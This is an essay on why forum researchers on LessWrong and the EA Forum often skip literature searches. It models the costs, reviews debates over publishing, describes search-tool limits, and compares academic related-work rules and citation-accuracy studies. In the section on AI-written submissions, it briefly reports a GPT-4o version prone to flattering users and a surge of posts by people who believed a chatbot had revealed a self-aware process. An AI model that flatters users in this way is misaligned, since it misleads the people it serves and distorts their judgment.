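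Other authors resented having to share credit with academics. That is a reason not to cite academic work, and also a reason not to search for it if an author would feel obliged to cite whatever they found, especially on sites where upvotes reward new ideas. Patent law creates the same temptation by requiring inventors to disclose the relevant prior work they know about but not to search for it. We can only guess how many forum authors have avoided a search for this reason.

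An author may also say that a post is only thinking aloud. This is a good reason not to survey prior work when both the post and its audience are small. If an author spent two hours on a post for 100 readers, even a search before starting would take 3 hours and save the community an expected 0.2 × (2 + 8.3), or about 2.1 hours. Participants in an EA Forum discussion about reading before posting made a similar distinction. One thought that a quick, tentative idea needed little background reading, but that someone spending many hours on a confident argument should know the literature, especially if they were arguing against experts.

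Authors can't know in advance how many people will read a post. A casual post can become popular, and it is usually easier to read than a paper on the same subject. Many forum authors try to deal with this by opening with an "epistemic status", a note on how confident they are. In the same discussion, one person doubted that readers remember these notes, but couldn't recall a specific example. Another pointed to experiments in which participants kept relying on information after learning that it was false. Warning them beforehand that they might be misled reduced the effect but didn't remove it, and specific warnings worked better than vague ones. The experiments tested false information rather than missing references, but they suggest that a label won't fully protect readers who mistake a rough idea for an established one. Readers also can't find the earlier version of an idea from a label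 alone.

The last explanation is that junior researchers don't know how to use the literature. The researcher behind the 2022 draft came to believe that junior people think the literature matters, but often don't know how to read a paper quickly or check that they have understood its idea. A contributor to *How do you balance reading and thinking*, an EA Forum discussion, thought that very smart people with technical training often read too little about social problems, some because they distrusted the softer sciences and others because they didn't know where to look.

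If lack of skill is the main problem, the model gives a different result. Suppose a beginner needs 10 hours to search and has a 10% chance of success. The expected saving is 1 hour for the author and about 2.7 hours for the whole community, so a rule that forced this author to search would take more time than it saved. A lesson in reading papers, or a good survey by somebody else, would lower c and raise p.

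This explanation rests on one person's experience, but that person strongly supported related-work sections in 2022 and has since come to support them less. That makes the account more persuasive than a guess from someone who had always opposed them. Newcomers could also avoid much of the problem by following some recent advice. *How I think about my research process* recommends replicating and extending an existing paper as a good way to start, particularly for people without a mentor. An author who does this knows about at least one piece of prior work from the outset.

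A broader complaint is that LessWrong's culture discourages people from building on others' work. One reader, responding to *Part 2* of a rant about that culture, saw no such discouragement and pointed out that people can read everything relevant while coming up with their own arguments. Neither side offered much evidence.

### Steven Byrnes's defence of not searching

Some researchers defend skipping the literature search as good practice. In a LessWrong comment, Steven Byrnes objected to the suggestion that reinventing an idea means something has gone wrong. He argued that researchers have limited time, which they can spend on understanding earlier thinkers or on trying to work out the right answer themselves. He thought it was "nuts" to insist that they finish all the reading before they start thinking, and said they should divide their time however they expect to work best.

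Byrnes often thinks first, assuming he is probably reinventing something but that finding the earlier version isn't worth his time. If a reader then mentions prior work in the comments, he is grateful, and he thinks "nothing went wrong anywhere in this process".

This argument is stronger than it may look, because a reader who already knows the older work can name it in a minute, while the author might need hours to find it. In the invented example, suppose the author has already done the work and is deciding whether to search before posting. If commenters would supply the missing reference in time for 10% of the readers, the expected benefit of searching falls to 3 hours, which is exactly how long the search takes. If they would reach more readers than that, the author should publish without searching and wait for comments.

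The case is different for an author who hasn't started the work, because comments on the finished post can't give back the 10 hours. Skipping the search would then be better for the community only if commenters informed more than 70% of the readers. Byrnes's defence is therefore much stronger for skipping a search just before publication than for skipping one at the start of a long project. It also works only if someone who knows the older work reads the post, which is less likely when the post is obscure or the older work comes from a distant academic field.

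Byrnes's comment is an example of the practice. He passed on a secondhand report that a book on game-theoretic probability contained many ideas that forum users would attribute to logical induction. Another user thanked him for the link, though Byrnes had not read the book himself, so his readers learned that a precedent might exist but not how close it was. Comments are a good source of references, but a commenter has no particular reason to make the comparison that a related-work section requires.

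Byrnes could add that the author's 10 hours aren't entirely wasted, because people learn by working things out. *Rediscovery, the mind's curare* makes this point and also argues that a second version of an idea may be clearer than the first or reach readers at a better time. Its title compares the fear of unoriginality to a paralysing poison. This fear encourages authors to do some research before they write, but it can also stop them from publishing new ideas.

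Other LessWrong users have described this paralysis. One spent years telling themselves that they had to read everything about decision theory before they could think about it, and made basically no progress until they gave up waiting. Another used to research topics thoroughly before stating a view, but often lost interest before writing anything, and suspected that the reading had sometimes overwritten the subtler parts of the original idea. Since this work left no public trace, nobody could correct the user's misconceptions. Requiring literature searches could increase these losses, and nobody would notice, because nobody can count unwritten posts.

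### Are independent attempts really independent?

Byrnes's argument is mostly about how one researcher should spend their time. *In defence of ignorant thinking* argues that a field benefits when newcomers think before they read. People approach a subject with different intuitions and questions, and once they have learned the established way of framing it, they find it hard to invent another. Most attempts at a new framing will fail, so each newcomer might do better to continue existing work, but the field needs somebody to find the rare approach that succeeds.

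By this argument, authors may read too much because they ignore how their originality benefits the field, whereas in the model they read too little because they ignore the benefit to their readers. The post softens the point by noting that anyone who succeeds gets the status. But if an early search deprived the field of more than about 2.3 hours' worth of originality, the author in the invented example would be right to skip it for everyone's sake.

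Simulations offer some support. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026), simulated scientists could adopt theories that seemed to do better than their own. When they strongly preferred such theories, they converged on a few. They became very good at discarding the worst theories, but the best quarter of their theories got worse because fewer scientists were exploring alternatives. *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* (2023), a paper about how to organize a large astronomy project, cites models in which less connected communities are more likely to reach the truth but take longer. That delay would worry alignment researchers who think they have little time.

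But the simulated scientists were copying one another's theories, which is nearly the opposite of reading earlier work to explain how a new idea differs from it. Reading may still pull an author towards the established view, but these simulations don't show how strongly.

The argument also assumes that people who think alone will come up with different ideas. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) agreed that the field needs many uncorrelated bets, since funders are poor at predicting which researchers will succeed. But he found that newcomers' ideas are strongly correlated in practice. He guessed that about 75% of those who came from machine learning began with some version of training an AI to help align AI.

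Suppose each distinct idea has a 5% chance of success. Twenty newcomers with 20 different ideas would have a 64% chance of at least one success. If 15 of them (Wentworth's 75%) started with the same idea and the other 5 each had their own, there would be only 6 distinct ideas, and the chance would fall to 26%. The 5% is invented, and the 75% is Wentworth's guess from experience. But if he is roughly right, a little reading could make newcomers' work more varied, because the 15 would find out that others had already tried their idea and could move on to another.

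One compromise is to think first and read later. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026), a study of groups of language models, describes a principle from research on collective intelligence that disagreement helps a group if it dissolves as the group reaches a consensus, but does harm if it persists. The study's results fit this principle for one model. For another, temporary dissent helped only when the group also revised its views, rather than just voicing different ones. Applied to the forums, the principle suggests that authors should work alone for a while and then compare their results with what others have done.

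An EA Forum user recommended that authors work in roughly this order: write the post, read the literature, and revise before publishing. A search helps the author least once the post is written, because the work is finished. The LessWrong user who worried about overwriting original ideas had considered the same routine but admitted to rarely following it.

### The argument over "Publish or perish"

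David Krueger, an academic AI safety researcher, wrote *Publish or perish* after several conversations in which he urged safety researchers outside academia to publish at machine-learning conferences. They told him that they could already talk to everyone they wanted to work with, that they didn't know how to write conference papers, and finally that none of them had the time or motivation. Krueger concluded that they had an incentive problem, and that funders should pay them only if they produced work that outsiders could follow.

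Byrnes, a reader, objected that the effort might be better spent elsewhere. He accepted that publishing could be worthwhile for particular people, but saw no reason to think that nearly everyone was making the mistake of publishing too little. David Manheim, who writes for both journals and the forums, replied that nearly everyone was making that mistake because publication is a public good, with most of its benefits going to people other than the author. He argued that authors will publish too little if they weigh only their own costs and benefits, and that they should consider what the field gains.

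This is the same gap as between pT and p(T + Nt), although Manheim was discussing publication in general, not the search for prior work. He also doubted that authors could judge the benefits to themselves. He wrote that it is easy to believe you are making progress on work that reviewers would quickly reject as "duplicative of work you're unaware of".

Byrnes thought incentives could also push the other way. Researchers get jobs, grants and status for visible signs of progress, so they have a reason to produce too many of those and too little actual progress. He estimated that, for some people and projects, preparing conference papers would cut the time for research and for explaining it to other safety researchers by half or more. He thought a readable blog post might reach as many machine-learning researchers with far less effort. Manheim answered that many forum posts were not readable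 enough to reach them, and that authors who had never been through peer review might lack the skills to write better ones. He agreed that an author could get many of the benefits by posting a preprint, a paper that hasn't been peer reviewed.

Neither Manheim nor Byrnes had data on how much time authors lose to publishing or how much readers gain from it. On the narrower question of whether to search for prior work, though, Manheim has the better case. Byrnes objects mainly to the time and effort publishing takes, and a search of a few hours takes far less than writing a conference paper and getting it through review. An author could agree with Byrnes about conferences and still spend an afternoon looking for precedents.

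Byrnes also said he engages with neuroscientists without publishing in their journals. He writes posts for them, emails them questions about their papers, and sometimes asks for feedback before publishing a post that discusses their work. Manheim replied that Byrnes was unusually proactive and that the typical community member would do better to follow his example. If so, Byrnes can skip some formal searches because he learns about prior work in other ways, and a newcomer who copies only the skipping will miss much more. In the same thread, an outside reader complained that forum users were discussing "semiotic physics" as though nobody had thought of it before. The reader took the term to mean the study of language models as complex dynamical systems but named no earlier work, so the complaint remains unchecked.

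Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that researchers who don't publish keep a "moat" around their work, because outsiders have to come to them to learn about it and better-qualified rivals stay away. He later clarified that he was describing the effect of their behaviour, not accusing anyone of bad motives. Another participant took the researchers' stated reasons as their real ones, and thought that either publishing really did take too much effort, or people exaggerated the effort because academic writing is boring and frustrating. Exaggeration seems a more plausible explanation than the moat and would also apply to literature searches, but nobody in the thread had evidence for either.

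A questionnaire could separate some of these explanations. For a random sample of posts, researchers could ask each author how long the work took, how long they spent looking for precedents, and how many readers they had expected. If authors consider only their own time, they should search more before longer projects, but no more before posts they expect to be popular. If skill is the obstacle, experienced researchers should search more successfully than beginners in the same amount of time. The questionnaire could also ask authors to estimate their chance of finding something useful, and specialists could then search on their behalf. If authors typically guessed 5% and the specialists succeeded 30% of the time, many authors would be skipping searches because they had underestimated their chance of success, and telling them so might change their behaviour.

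## How hard is it to find earlier work on the forums?

In the model of the author's decision, p is the chance that useful prior work exists times the chance that the author's search would find it if it does. If those chances are 50% and 40%, p is 20%, as in the invented example. A search tool that raised the second chance to 80% would double p to 40%. A 3-hour search would then save the author 4 hours on average, which would be a selfish reason to do it.

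As the forums grow, it becomes more likely that somebody has already posted an idea, but also harder to find the post.

### How much there is to search

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) counted alignment articles on the Alignment Forum and on arXiv, a preprint website. The number grew from fewer than 20 a year in 2017 to over 400 in 2022. The later figure is best read as a minimum, because the collection held 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 preprints by June 2022. If nearly all of these appeared after 2017, they averaged more than 500 a year.

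LessWrong is much larger because it covers many subjects besides alignment. *lesswrong 260509*, a public copy of the site from May 2026, contains 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments. The posts average 1,324 words each, or about 61 million words in total. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need two years to read the posts and more than three years to read the comments.

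A thorough search has to include the comments, because some prior work appears only there. Steven Byrnes also argues that authors can rely on commenters to supply missing references. However, about 26% of the posts have no comments, and half have four or fewer. Some of these are event announcements, which nobody would expect to start a discussion, but many authors clearly can't count on a comment from someone who knows the earlier work.

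In April 2026, the builder of a search tool made another copy of LessWrong, which held 36,220 posts. It left out posts with karma below 5, so the two totals can't show how fast the site is growing. It is better to compare the May 2026 copy with the roughly 28,000 LessWrong posts that Kirchner and colleagues had collected by mid-2022. If both collections used similar rules for including posts, the site has since gained about 4,000 to 4,500 posts a year, depending on whether the 2022 figure included the Alignment Forum's posts.

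The pace was probably faster by late 2025. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs both sites, people published 748 posts on LessWrong in November 2025. That month was unusual because 41 writers were taking part in Inkhaven, a residency where they had to publish something every day, and they wrote about 212 of the posts. The other 536 still come to about 18 a day.

It is harder to tell how many of these posts are about AI. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*, a 2022 post by a member of the LessWrong team, reported that none of the site's main topics accounted for more than 30% of posts in 2021. AI began to dominate around April 2022, while the number of posts on most other topics stayed the same. The post linked the change to a very pessimistic essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the release of impressive new models, and programmes bringing new people into alignment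 research. Nobody seems to have published a similar breakdown for 2025 or 2026.

One reader replied that there was too much AI writing to keep up with, so they read almost none of it. When they skimmed posts, most seemed to be about something they had thought about before. Few cited earlier work, so the reader couldn't tell whether an author was adding to an old idea, explaining it better or reinventing it, and usually gave up. This also weakens Byrnes's argument, since someone who recognizes most of the ideas could have pointed out the earlier versions.

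### Submissions written with language models

Lightcone Infrastructure reported that new content posted to LessWrong more than tripled in 2025, and that much of it broke the site's rules on AI-written text. Rejections jumped in March, which Lightcone attributed to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o prone to flattering users.

In mid-2025, one moderator estimated that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about a strange, self-aware process they believed they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. Judging by a colleague's figures, the average was closer to 8 a day, up from less than one. A reader wondered whether chatbots were sending these people to LessWrong, and spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to post such material. All of them included LessWrong among their suggestions.

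By early 2026 the moderators were seeing fewer of these posts and more that looked like ordinary research. A typical author had spent months running machine-learning experiments with a chatbot's help and wrote in the language of interpretability, but usually didn't explain why the experiments were interesting or how they related to discussion on the site. The moderators disagreed about whether a few of these submissions were legitimate. A clear account of prior work might help an author convince them, though a chatbot can also write a plausible one.

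The moderators reject most of this material and list it on a separate page, so it doesn't clutter the site for people searching it. Its main effect is to take up the moderators' time. Lightcone built them a new review screen, modelled on an email program, which cut the time they spend on processing by about 40%.

In March 2026, LessWrong also began requiring authors to put any text that a language model wrote or substantially edited into a labelled block. They don't have to label light edits, or facts and arguments that a model helped them find if they write these up in their own words. So they can use AI to look for prior work without disclosing it.

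One user thought this was the wrong way round, because it mattered more to know whether a model had supplied the facts than whether it had supplied the wording. The user suggested flagging any fact that came from a model and that the author hadn't checked. Someone else replied that relying on a model's bad information was much like relying on a careless Google search, because in both cases the author had failed to check. Both have a point, but claims about novelty are unusually hard to check. If a chatbot wrongly tells an author that nobody has tried an idea, the author may repeat this in good faith, and readers won't know that the claim came from a chatbot.

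In July, the EA Forum (2026) instead began testing automatic labels based on an AI detector's score. It had previously asked authors to disclose their use of AI. Some who had used none, or had used it only for research, added unnecessary notices, while others claimed to have substantially edited text on which they had spent little effort.

### What researchers complained about in 2022

The team that compiled the 2022 collection of alignment research also surveyed alignment researchers about how they worked and what AI tools they would like. Twenty-two people replied, about half of whom published mainly on the Alignment Forum.

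Asked about bottlenecks, survey respondents mentioned having too many papers and posts to read, trouble finding the relevant ones, and a worsening signal-to-noise ratio. Some found it hard to know what people had already done and who was working on what. One wanted help finding out whether someone had already thought about "the same thing but with different names for everything", and expected this to save a lot of time.

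Even before ChatGPT existed, some of them worried that AI would add to the problem. One feared that writing assistants would lead to too many forum posts, making the good ones harder to pick out and causing people to overlook newcomers' good ideas. The submissions of 2025 suggest that the concern about quantity was justified.

The survey is too small to show how common any of these problems were. Even if the 22 respondents had been a random sample, the true share of researchers who published mainly on the Alignment Forum could have been between about 30% and 70%. The respondents also chose to take part, and people who are frustrated with their tools may be more likely to answer questions about them. The write-up lists the complaints but not how many people made each one, and only one of the responses it quotes mentions different names. The survey does show that some researchers had this problem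 in 2022, when few of them could have asked a chatbot to do the searching.

### How different names defeat a keyword search

A keyword search engine prepares an index in advance, much like the one at the back of a book. For each word, the index lists all the documents that contain it. When someone types a query, the engine looks up each word, collects the documents on those lists and gives each one a score. In a common scheme, a matching word adds more to a document's score if it appears there often and if few other documents contain it. A standard measure of a word's rarity is

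log(N/n),

where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 45,933 posts, a word that appears in 45 of them has a weight of about 6.9, using natural logarithms. A word that appears in 20,000 has a weight of about 0.8, so a match on the rare word counts for roughly eight times as much.

Keyword search works very well for anyone who knows the right word. "SolidGoldMagikarp", for example, rarely appears in posts that aren't about glitch tokens, so searching for it finds the relevant ones. Search works much less well for an author checking whether an idea already exists, because an earlier post may use a different name for it.

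Earlier work can be hard to find when it uses different terms, as with activation steering. Researchers who study image generators had been using a similar trick for years before Alex Turner's team tried it on GPT-2-XL. To make a face smile, the image researchers average a network's internal codes for smiling faces, subtract the average for unsmiling faces, and add the difference to that face's code. But they call this adding an "attribute vector" in "latent space", and usually don't mention steering or activations.

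Suppose someone on the forums has the idea of steering a language model and searches for "activation steering" with an engine that covers both forum posts and papers. The engine looks up each word separately. It finds documents on neural networks and some on chemistry for "activation", and documents on language models, committees and cars for "steering". It ranks documents containing both words first, and most of those are relevant. A paper about smiling faces that uses neither word isn't on either list, so it won't appear anywhere in the results.

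The author could try a more general word, such as "vector", which both groups use. But people writing about linear algebra or malaria use it too, and such a common word has little weight in search rankings. The paper on faces would appear, perhaps several hundred places down. A search for "attribute vector" would bring it close to the top, but an author who has never read anything from that field has no reason to try the phrase.

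Search engines can partly reduce the problem. Many treat "steer" and "steering" as the same word, and some use lists of synonyms, but a list helps only if somebody has entered the two fields' terms as equivalents. Semantic search is designed to match meanings instead of words.

An author who doesn't know other fields' terms for an idea can miss much of the earlier work on it. Suppose 20 works are relevant. Nine use the forum's terms, seven use the terms of image research, and four use the terms of *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, the weight-editing paper that Dan Hendrycks wanted Turner to discuss. A search with the forum's terms can find at most 9 of the 20, a recall of 45%, no matter how many pages of results the author reads. A second search with the image researchers' terms could raise recall to 80%.

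An author can learn those terms from the most closely related paper they already know, or from someone in the other field. Turner learned them from a critic in the comments after he had published.

Forum writers can also miss each other's posts when they use different vocabulary, as may have happened with Redwood Research's notes on glitch tokens.

### What LessWrong's own search offers

LessWrong has a search box, but there seems to be no public account of how it currently ranks results. The best evidence of how well it works comes from users. In *LessWrong’s UX may not be living up to its ideas*, an enthusiastic reader complained that it was very hard to find a specific post with the search. They often couldn't find articles they vaguely remembered, even when they thought they had enough detail, and they found the site's tags too broad to help much.

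A commenter agreed that the search was poor and recommended using Google instead, adding "site:lesswrong.com" to limit the results to LessWrong. Another suggestion in the thread was to ask a language model to search the site, which would often be quicker.

These complaints are about finding a post the user has already read. Such a user knows the post exists and may remember some of its wording, but an author checking whether an idea is new has neither advantage. If search often fails these users, it probably fails authors more often. Authors won't notice, because an empty results page looks the same whether the idea is new or the search missed an earlier post.

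The commenter doubted that better tools would solve the whole problem, since newcomers would still have to read a great deal. Anyone could already write a post organizing past discussions of a topic, but almost nobody did.

By mid-2026, at least two users had built their own semantic search tools for LessWrong. One of them, commenting on *Semantic search over every LessWrong post*, hoped that semantic search would soon become a core feature of the site. LessWrong evidently didn't have it then, and there is no sign that the site has added it since.

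Lightcone has put more work into helping readers keep up with new writing. In 2025 it built a front-page feed that picks both recent and older posts for each reader. A staff member who read LessWrong for about two hours a day had found that the old list of recent discussion no longer showed them what they wanted. The feed may occasionally show an author a relevant post from years ago, but only by luck, because the author can't use it to look for one.

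### Google and Google Scholar

Searching LessWrong through Google helps because Google recognizes many synonyms. But academics looking for prior work are more likely to use Google Scholar, which searches scholarly writing and counts citations. Its coverage of forum posts appears patchy.

Users discussing *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts* couldn't work out how Google Scholar had chosen the posts, and it had got some of the titles wrong. Another user found only about 48 links from the EA Forum listed there. A commenter on *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* thought that Google Scholar probably used Google's ordinary web crawl, then extracted citations with its own processing. If so, it can already reach the posts, and the difficulty is recognizing them as works to list and cite.

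Nobody seems to have measured Google Scholar's coverage of LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Anyone could get a rough figure in an afternoon by searching Google Scholar for the titles of 100 randomly chosen Alignment Forum posts.

Forum posts are also inconvenient to cite. *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* complained that neither site made it easy to cite a post in an academic paper, although MathOverflow, a site where mathematicians answer one another's questions, already did. *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform* argued that the lack of a citation tool partly explained why policy reports ignored research on the forums. This seems to overstate the tool's importance, since an author can copy out a title and date by hand in a minute. But citations do affect what people find. Google Scholar tends to rank heavily cited works higher, and researchers often discover older work by following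 the references in a paper. If no paper cites a post, they are unlikely to find it either way.

Some forum users have urged authors to put suitable posts on arXiv as well, partly so that Google Scholar would list them. This would help most with theoretical research, which Kirchner and colleagues found more often on the Alignment Forum. Academics who search only Google Scholar are most likely to miss that work. Applied research tended to appear on arXiv, so forum authors who search only LessWrong are most likely to miss it.

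## How well do academic related-work rules perform?

Academic authors face much the same search problem as forum authors. NeurIPS accepted 207 papers in 2005 and 5,803 in 2025, according to *MasterSet* (2026), which tests software that recommends citations. At half an hour a paper, reading the 2025 papers alone would take nearly a year and a half of full-time work. But conferences have rules about prior work, and reviewers can reject papers that break them. These rules almost certainly make authors cite more than they would on a forum, but it is much less clear that they make authors know the literature better.

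### What NeurIPS and ICLR require

NeurIPS (2026) instructs reviewers in its guidelines to score each submission's originality from 1 to 4 and to ask whether it is clear how the work differs from earlier contributions, "with relevant citations provided". This is close to Hanson's situate norm. A paper can score well on originality without a new method if it shows something new about existing methods. But a paper whose results are already well known can get a "strong reject", the lowest of six overall scores. If a paper addresses a practical problem from another field, reviewers should also consider earlier work outside machine learning.

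ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, is less specific. In its 2026 guide, ICLR asks reviewers whether a paper's approach is "well-placed in the literature". In its 2027 instructions, it tells authors to cite all related work, including their own preprints.

Both conferences limit submissions to nine pages of main text, not counting references. Adding a reference therefore takes no space from the results, but explaining how it differs from the new work uses some of the nine pages. This encourages long reference lists with little explanation.

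Authors can't be expected to know about a paper that came out the week before the deadline, so both conferences set a cut-off. For 2026, NeurIPS generally counted papers that appeared online after March 1 as contemporaneous. Reviewers couldn't reject a submission because of a comparison with one, but NeurIPS still expected authors to cite and discuss such papers. Any paper that had influenced the authors counted as prior work whatever its date, and the area chair, who oversees a paper's reviewers, settled unclear cases. ICLR counted a paper as contemporaneous if a journal or conference had published it within two months of the deadline.

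NeurIPS and ICLR have different rules on preprints. NeurIPS treats a paper on arXiv like one in a journal. ICLR's 2026 guide excused authors for not knowing about work available only on arXiv. It strongly encouraged them to cite such work if they knew of it, but reviewers couldn't reject a paper for lacking a comparison with it.

This is a big exemption in AI research, where much new work appears on arXiv first. The exemption could have decided the steering dispute if Alex Turner had submitted his work to ICLR under these rules. Dan Hendrycks wanted a comparison with *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, but a reviewer could have rejected the submission for lacking one only if a journal or conference had published that paper early enough. In the model of the author's decision, the exemption makes q, the chance of being caught and rejected, zero for omitting work available only on arXiv.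 Selfish authors then search only if pT > c, as on the forums.

### What reviewers can catch

ICLR's guide includes a sample review that shows the check working well. The reviewer liked a paper on reinforcement learning but thought a specific earlier paper had already proved its second theorem. They asked whether the theorem extended the earlier result and whether the third theorem was completely new. The submission already discussed similar work but didn't make clear what was new, which was also the second critic's complaint about Turner's post. The reviewer offered to raise the score if the authors cleared this up.

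NeurIPS also asks reviewers who doubt a paper's novelty to provide references and point to the existing mechanism, because authors can't answer a vague objection. The reader who complained about "semiotic physics" without naming any earlier work would not have met that standard.

The check depends on a reviewer who knows the earlier work or looks for it. ICLR tells reviewers to look up any related work they need, but a hurried reviewer can easily skip this. NeurIPS has reviewers rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. Only a 5 means that they know the related work very well, and a 2 means that they quite likely don't know some of it. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, so anyone could count how many papers got in without any reviewer rating their confidence at 5.

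Anonymous review makes it awkward for reviewers to search for related work, because a search can easily turn up the author's own preprint and reveal who wrote the paper. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to major conferences on language research, allows reviewers to search but asks them to wait until they have read the whole paper and formed a first impression. Some reviewers will have run out of time by then.

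### How a systematic review differs

A typical related-work section is short. *RWGBench* (2026), a test of software that writes such sections, found an average of 673 words across 40,108 papers. In a smaller set of 100 peer-reviewed papers, the sections cited about 25 works each. Authors don't normally explain how they found these works, which others they considered but left out, or when they stopped searching. If a paper is missing, readers can't tell whether the authors thought it irrelevant or never found it.

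A systematic review is a literature review whose authors have to answer those questions. They try to collect all the evidence that meets criteria they set in advance. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) is a good example, partly because it is about citation.

They asked how often medical authors misreport the sources they cite, and whether the rate had changed over time. They registered a protocol in advance so that readers could check whether they had followed it. They accepted studies of any date and in any language, including dissertations and conference abstracts, but excluded studies of how people had cited one particular paper and studies of advertisements or websites.

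Next they updated their 2015 review by searching PubMed and Web of Science, two large databases, for work from January 2014 to October 2023. They detailed the searches in a supplement. They also checked the reference list of every study they included, which can find work that a keyword search misses because the work uses different terms.

The databases returned 5,094 records. At least two people independently screened the titles and abstracts, which left 52 reports to read in full. Eighteen met the criteria, and 28 studies from the earlier review brought the total to 46. A flowchart shows how many records dropped out along the way. Two people extracted the data separately, and the team emailed the original researchers when something was unclear. In the published paper, the team reports that they abandoned a planned analysis and couldn't obtain some Chinese papers.

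Only 18 of the 5,094 records were useful, a precision of about 0.35%. Systematic reviewers accept this because they want high recall. If each record took a minute, the first round of screening took each person 85 hours, about 28 times as long as the three-hour search in the invented example. Requiring this of every conference paper, let alone every forum post, would be absurd. But an author can list the sites they searched and the phrases they used in a minute or two, and a reader who knows another name for the idea can then see at once what the search would have missed.

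### Do academics cite the earlier work?

Medicine has the best evidence on this because its systematic reviews list the studies that bear on a question. In *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research*, Robinson and Goodman (2011) started from 227 meta-analyses published in 2004, each of which combined the results of at least four randomized trials. Together they covered 1,523 trials published between 1963 and 2004. For each trial, Robinson and Goodman identified the trials in the same meta-analysis that were more than a year older and counted how many of them its report cited.

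The resulting share is the recall of a trial's reference list, and its median was 0.21. To check whether authors were leaving out only small and unimportant trials, Robinson and Goodman also calculated the share of all earlier participants who had been in the cited trials. The median was 0.24, and it would have been much higher than the first figure if authors had favoured the large trials.

Of the 1,101 trials with at least five predecessors, 23% cited none of them and another 23% cited only one. The median report cited two earlier trials, however many there were. That is 40% of the earlier trials when there were five and 10% when there were 20, so reference lists became less complete as the evidence accumulated.

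These scores don't prove that the researchers were unaware of the earlier trials. Robinson and Goodman couldn't find out why trials had been left out, and noted that researchers may have considered the uncited trials when designing their own. A report that cited one good systematic review instead of 20 separate trials would have scored badly even if its author knew the evidence well.

Later studies suggest that neither explanation is enough. Only 41% of the published protocols (trial plans) examined in *The citation of relevant systematic reviews and randomised trials* cited a systematic review or an earlier trial that had informed the design. Among the 4,003 trials in *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021*, the share that cited at least one systematic review rose from 35.5% in 2007 and 2008 to 71.8% from 2020 onwards, but more than a quarter of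 recent trials still cited none.

People who write reviews miss earlier reviews too. *Justification of research using systematic reviews continues to be inconsistent* pools studies of this kind, including one that examined 52 meta-analyses in leading medical journals. Forty-five cited a recent meta-analysis on their topic, but overall the 52 cited only about two thirds of the earlier reviews.

These figures may not carry over to machine learning. It is fairly easy to tell whether two trials tested the same treatment, whereas experienced researchers couldn't agree on whether Turner's method was basically the same as task arithmetic. Medical researchers also have a stronger reason to search, since an unnecessary trial can harm patients. But someone writing about machine learning today can search far more easily than a doctor could in 1975, so we can't say whether machine learning should do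 better or worse. The medical evidence does show that a field can have peer review for decades while its authors leave out most of the directly relevant work.

Nobody seems to have repeated Robinson and Goodman's study for machine learning. The closest recent work is *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), a survey of 181 works on drawing insights from tables of data. It argues that researchers organize themselves by what they call their task instead of by the problem they are solving, and that works with similar designs "frequently remain unaware of one another". To test this, it mapped the citations between the works. Of the 8,473 references it extracted, 959 pointed to another work in the survey, or about five per work. It then measured whether works tended to cite others that used the same name for their task.

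Five out of a possible 180 sounds worse than it is, because nobody can cite work that doesn't exist yet, and a broad survey includes many works that are only loosely related. Authors may also know about a work and not cite it. But the survey describes the same problem an author searching for "activation steering" would have finding the papers on smiling faces. Anyone measuring citation also has to be careful about the data, because OpenAlex, a free citation database, yielded only 109 links between the surveyed works, compared with the 959 extracted for the survey.

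### Do academics describe it correctly?

A complete reference list doesn't help much if the author has misunderstood the sources on it. Baethge and Jergas combined the results of 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 citations in medical writing against their sources. They estimated that 16.9% were wrong in some way and 8.0% were seriously wrong, meaning that the source didn't support the claim at all. In one case, the sources cited for the claim that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome never mentioned the condition. A typical small error was to write "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

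The total also includes citations of a review for a finding that came from another paper. This credits whoever wrote the review instead of the researcher who did the work, though some people would call it lazy rather than wrong.

The studies varied a lot, and Baethge and Jergas calculated that a new one could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. They found no improvement since the 1980s, and only slightly lower rates in more prestigious journals. Their new total is lower than the 25.4% in their earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), but the two reviews counted differently. Authors often cite the same source several times, and the new review allows for this when a study reports only the number of sources. Recalculating the old studies in the same way gives 17.0%.

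If machine-learning papers had the same rate of serious errors, a related-work section with 25 citations would contain two on average. No comparable estimate exists for machine learning, but a 2026 complaint that many related-work sections misrepresent what they cite suggests that one would be worth making. Reviewers can miss obvious mistakes about existing work. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which used an AI system to look for errors in published AI papers, describes a 2018 ICLR paper that gave the size of an existing dataset as 30 million pairs. The dataset has about 0.3 million, yet the paper reported training on the first 15 million.

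Conferences have started to check that cited works exist. ICLR (2026) rejected papers with invented references, after at least three people had looked at each paper its software flagged. But a real reference may not support the sentence it's attached to.

A long reference list is also weak evidence that authors know the closest work. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) examined the reference lists of 250 papers and found many citations unrelated to the paper's topic, such as software libraries, standard datasets and widely used training algorithms. Authors have good reasons to cite these, but these citations don't show what is new about a paper. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) found that even many related-work sections contained many inessential citations. The argument over how many works Turner's post cited therefore seems mostly irrelevant, unlike Hendrycks's narrower complaint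 about one missing comparison.

### Why papers leave out forum posts

Academics also fail to cite forum posts, and again there is no count of how often. The logit lens would be a good place to start counting, because the name comes from nostalgebraist's 2020 post. Someone could collect the papers that use the term and check how many cite the post, how many cite only a later paper, and how many cite no source for it.

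Saphra and Wiegreffe found that many academics didn't know the forums existed, and Google Scholar's patchy coverage won't have helped. The conference rules give them little reason to look. ICLR excuses authors for not knowing about papers outside peer-reviewed venues. Its guide names only arXiv, but the same reasoning would cover a LessWrong post. NeurIPS refers to "papers that appeared online", which leaves it unclear whether a post counts.

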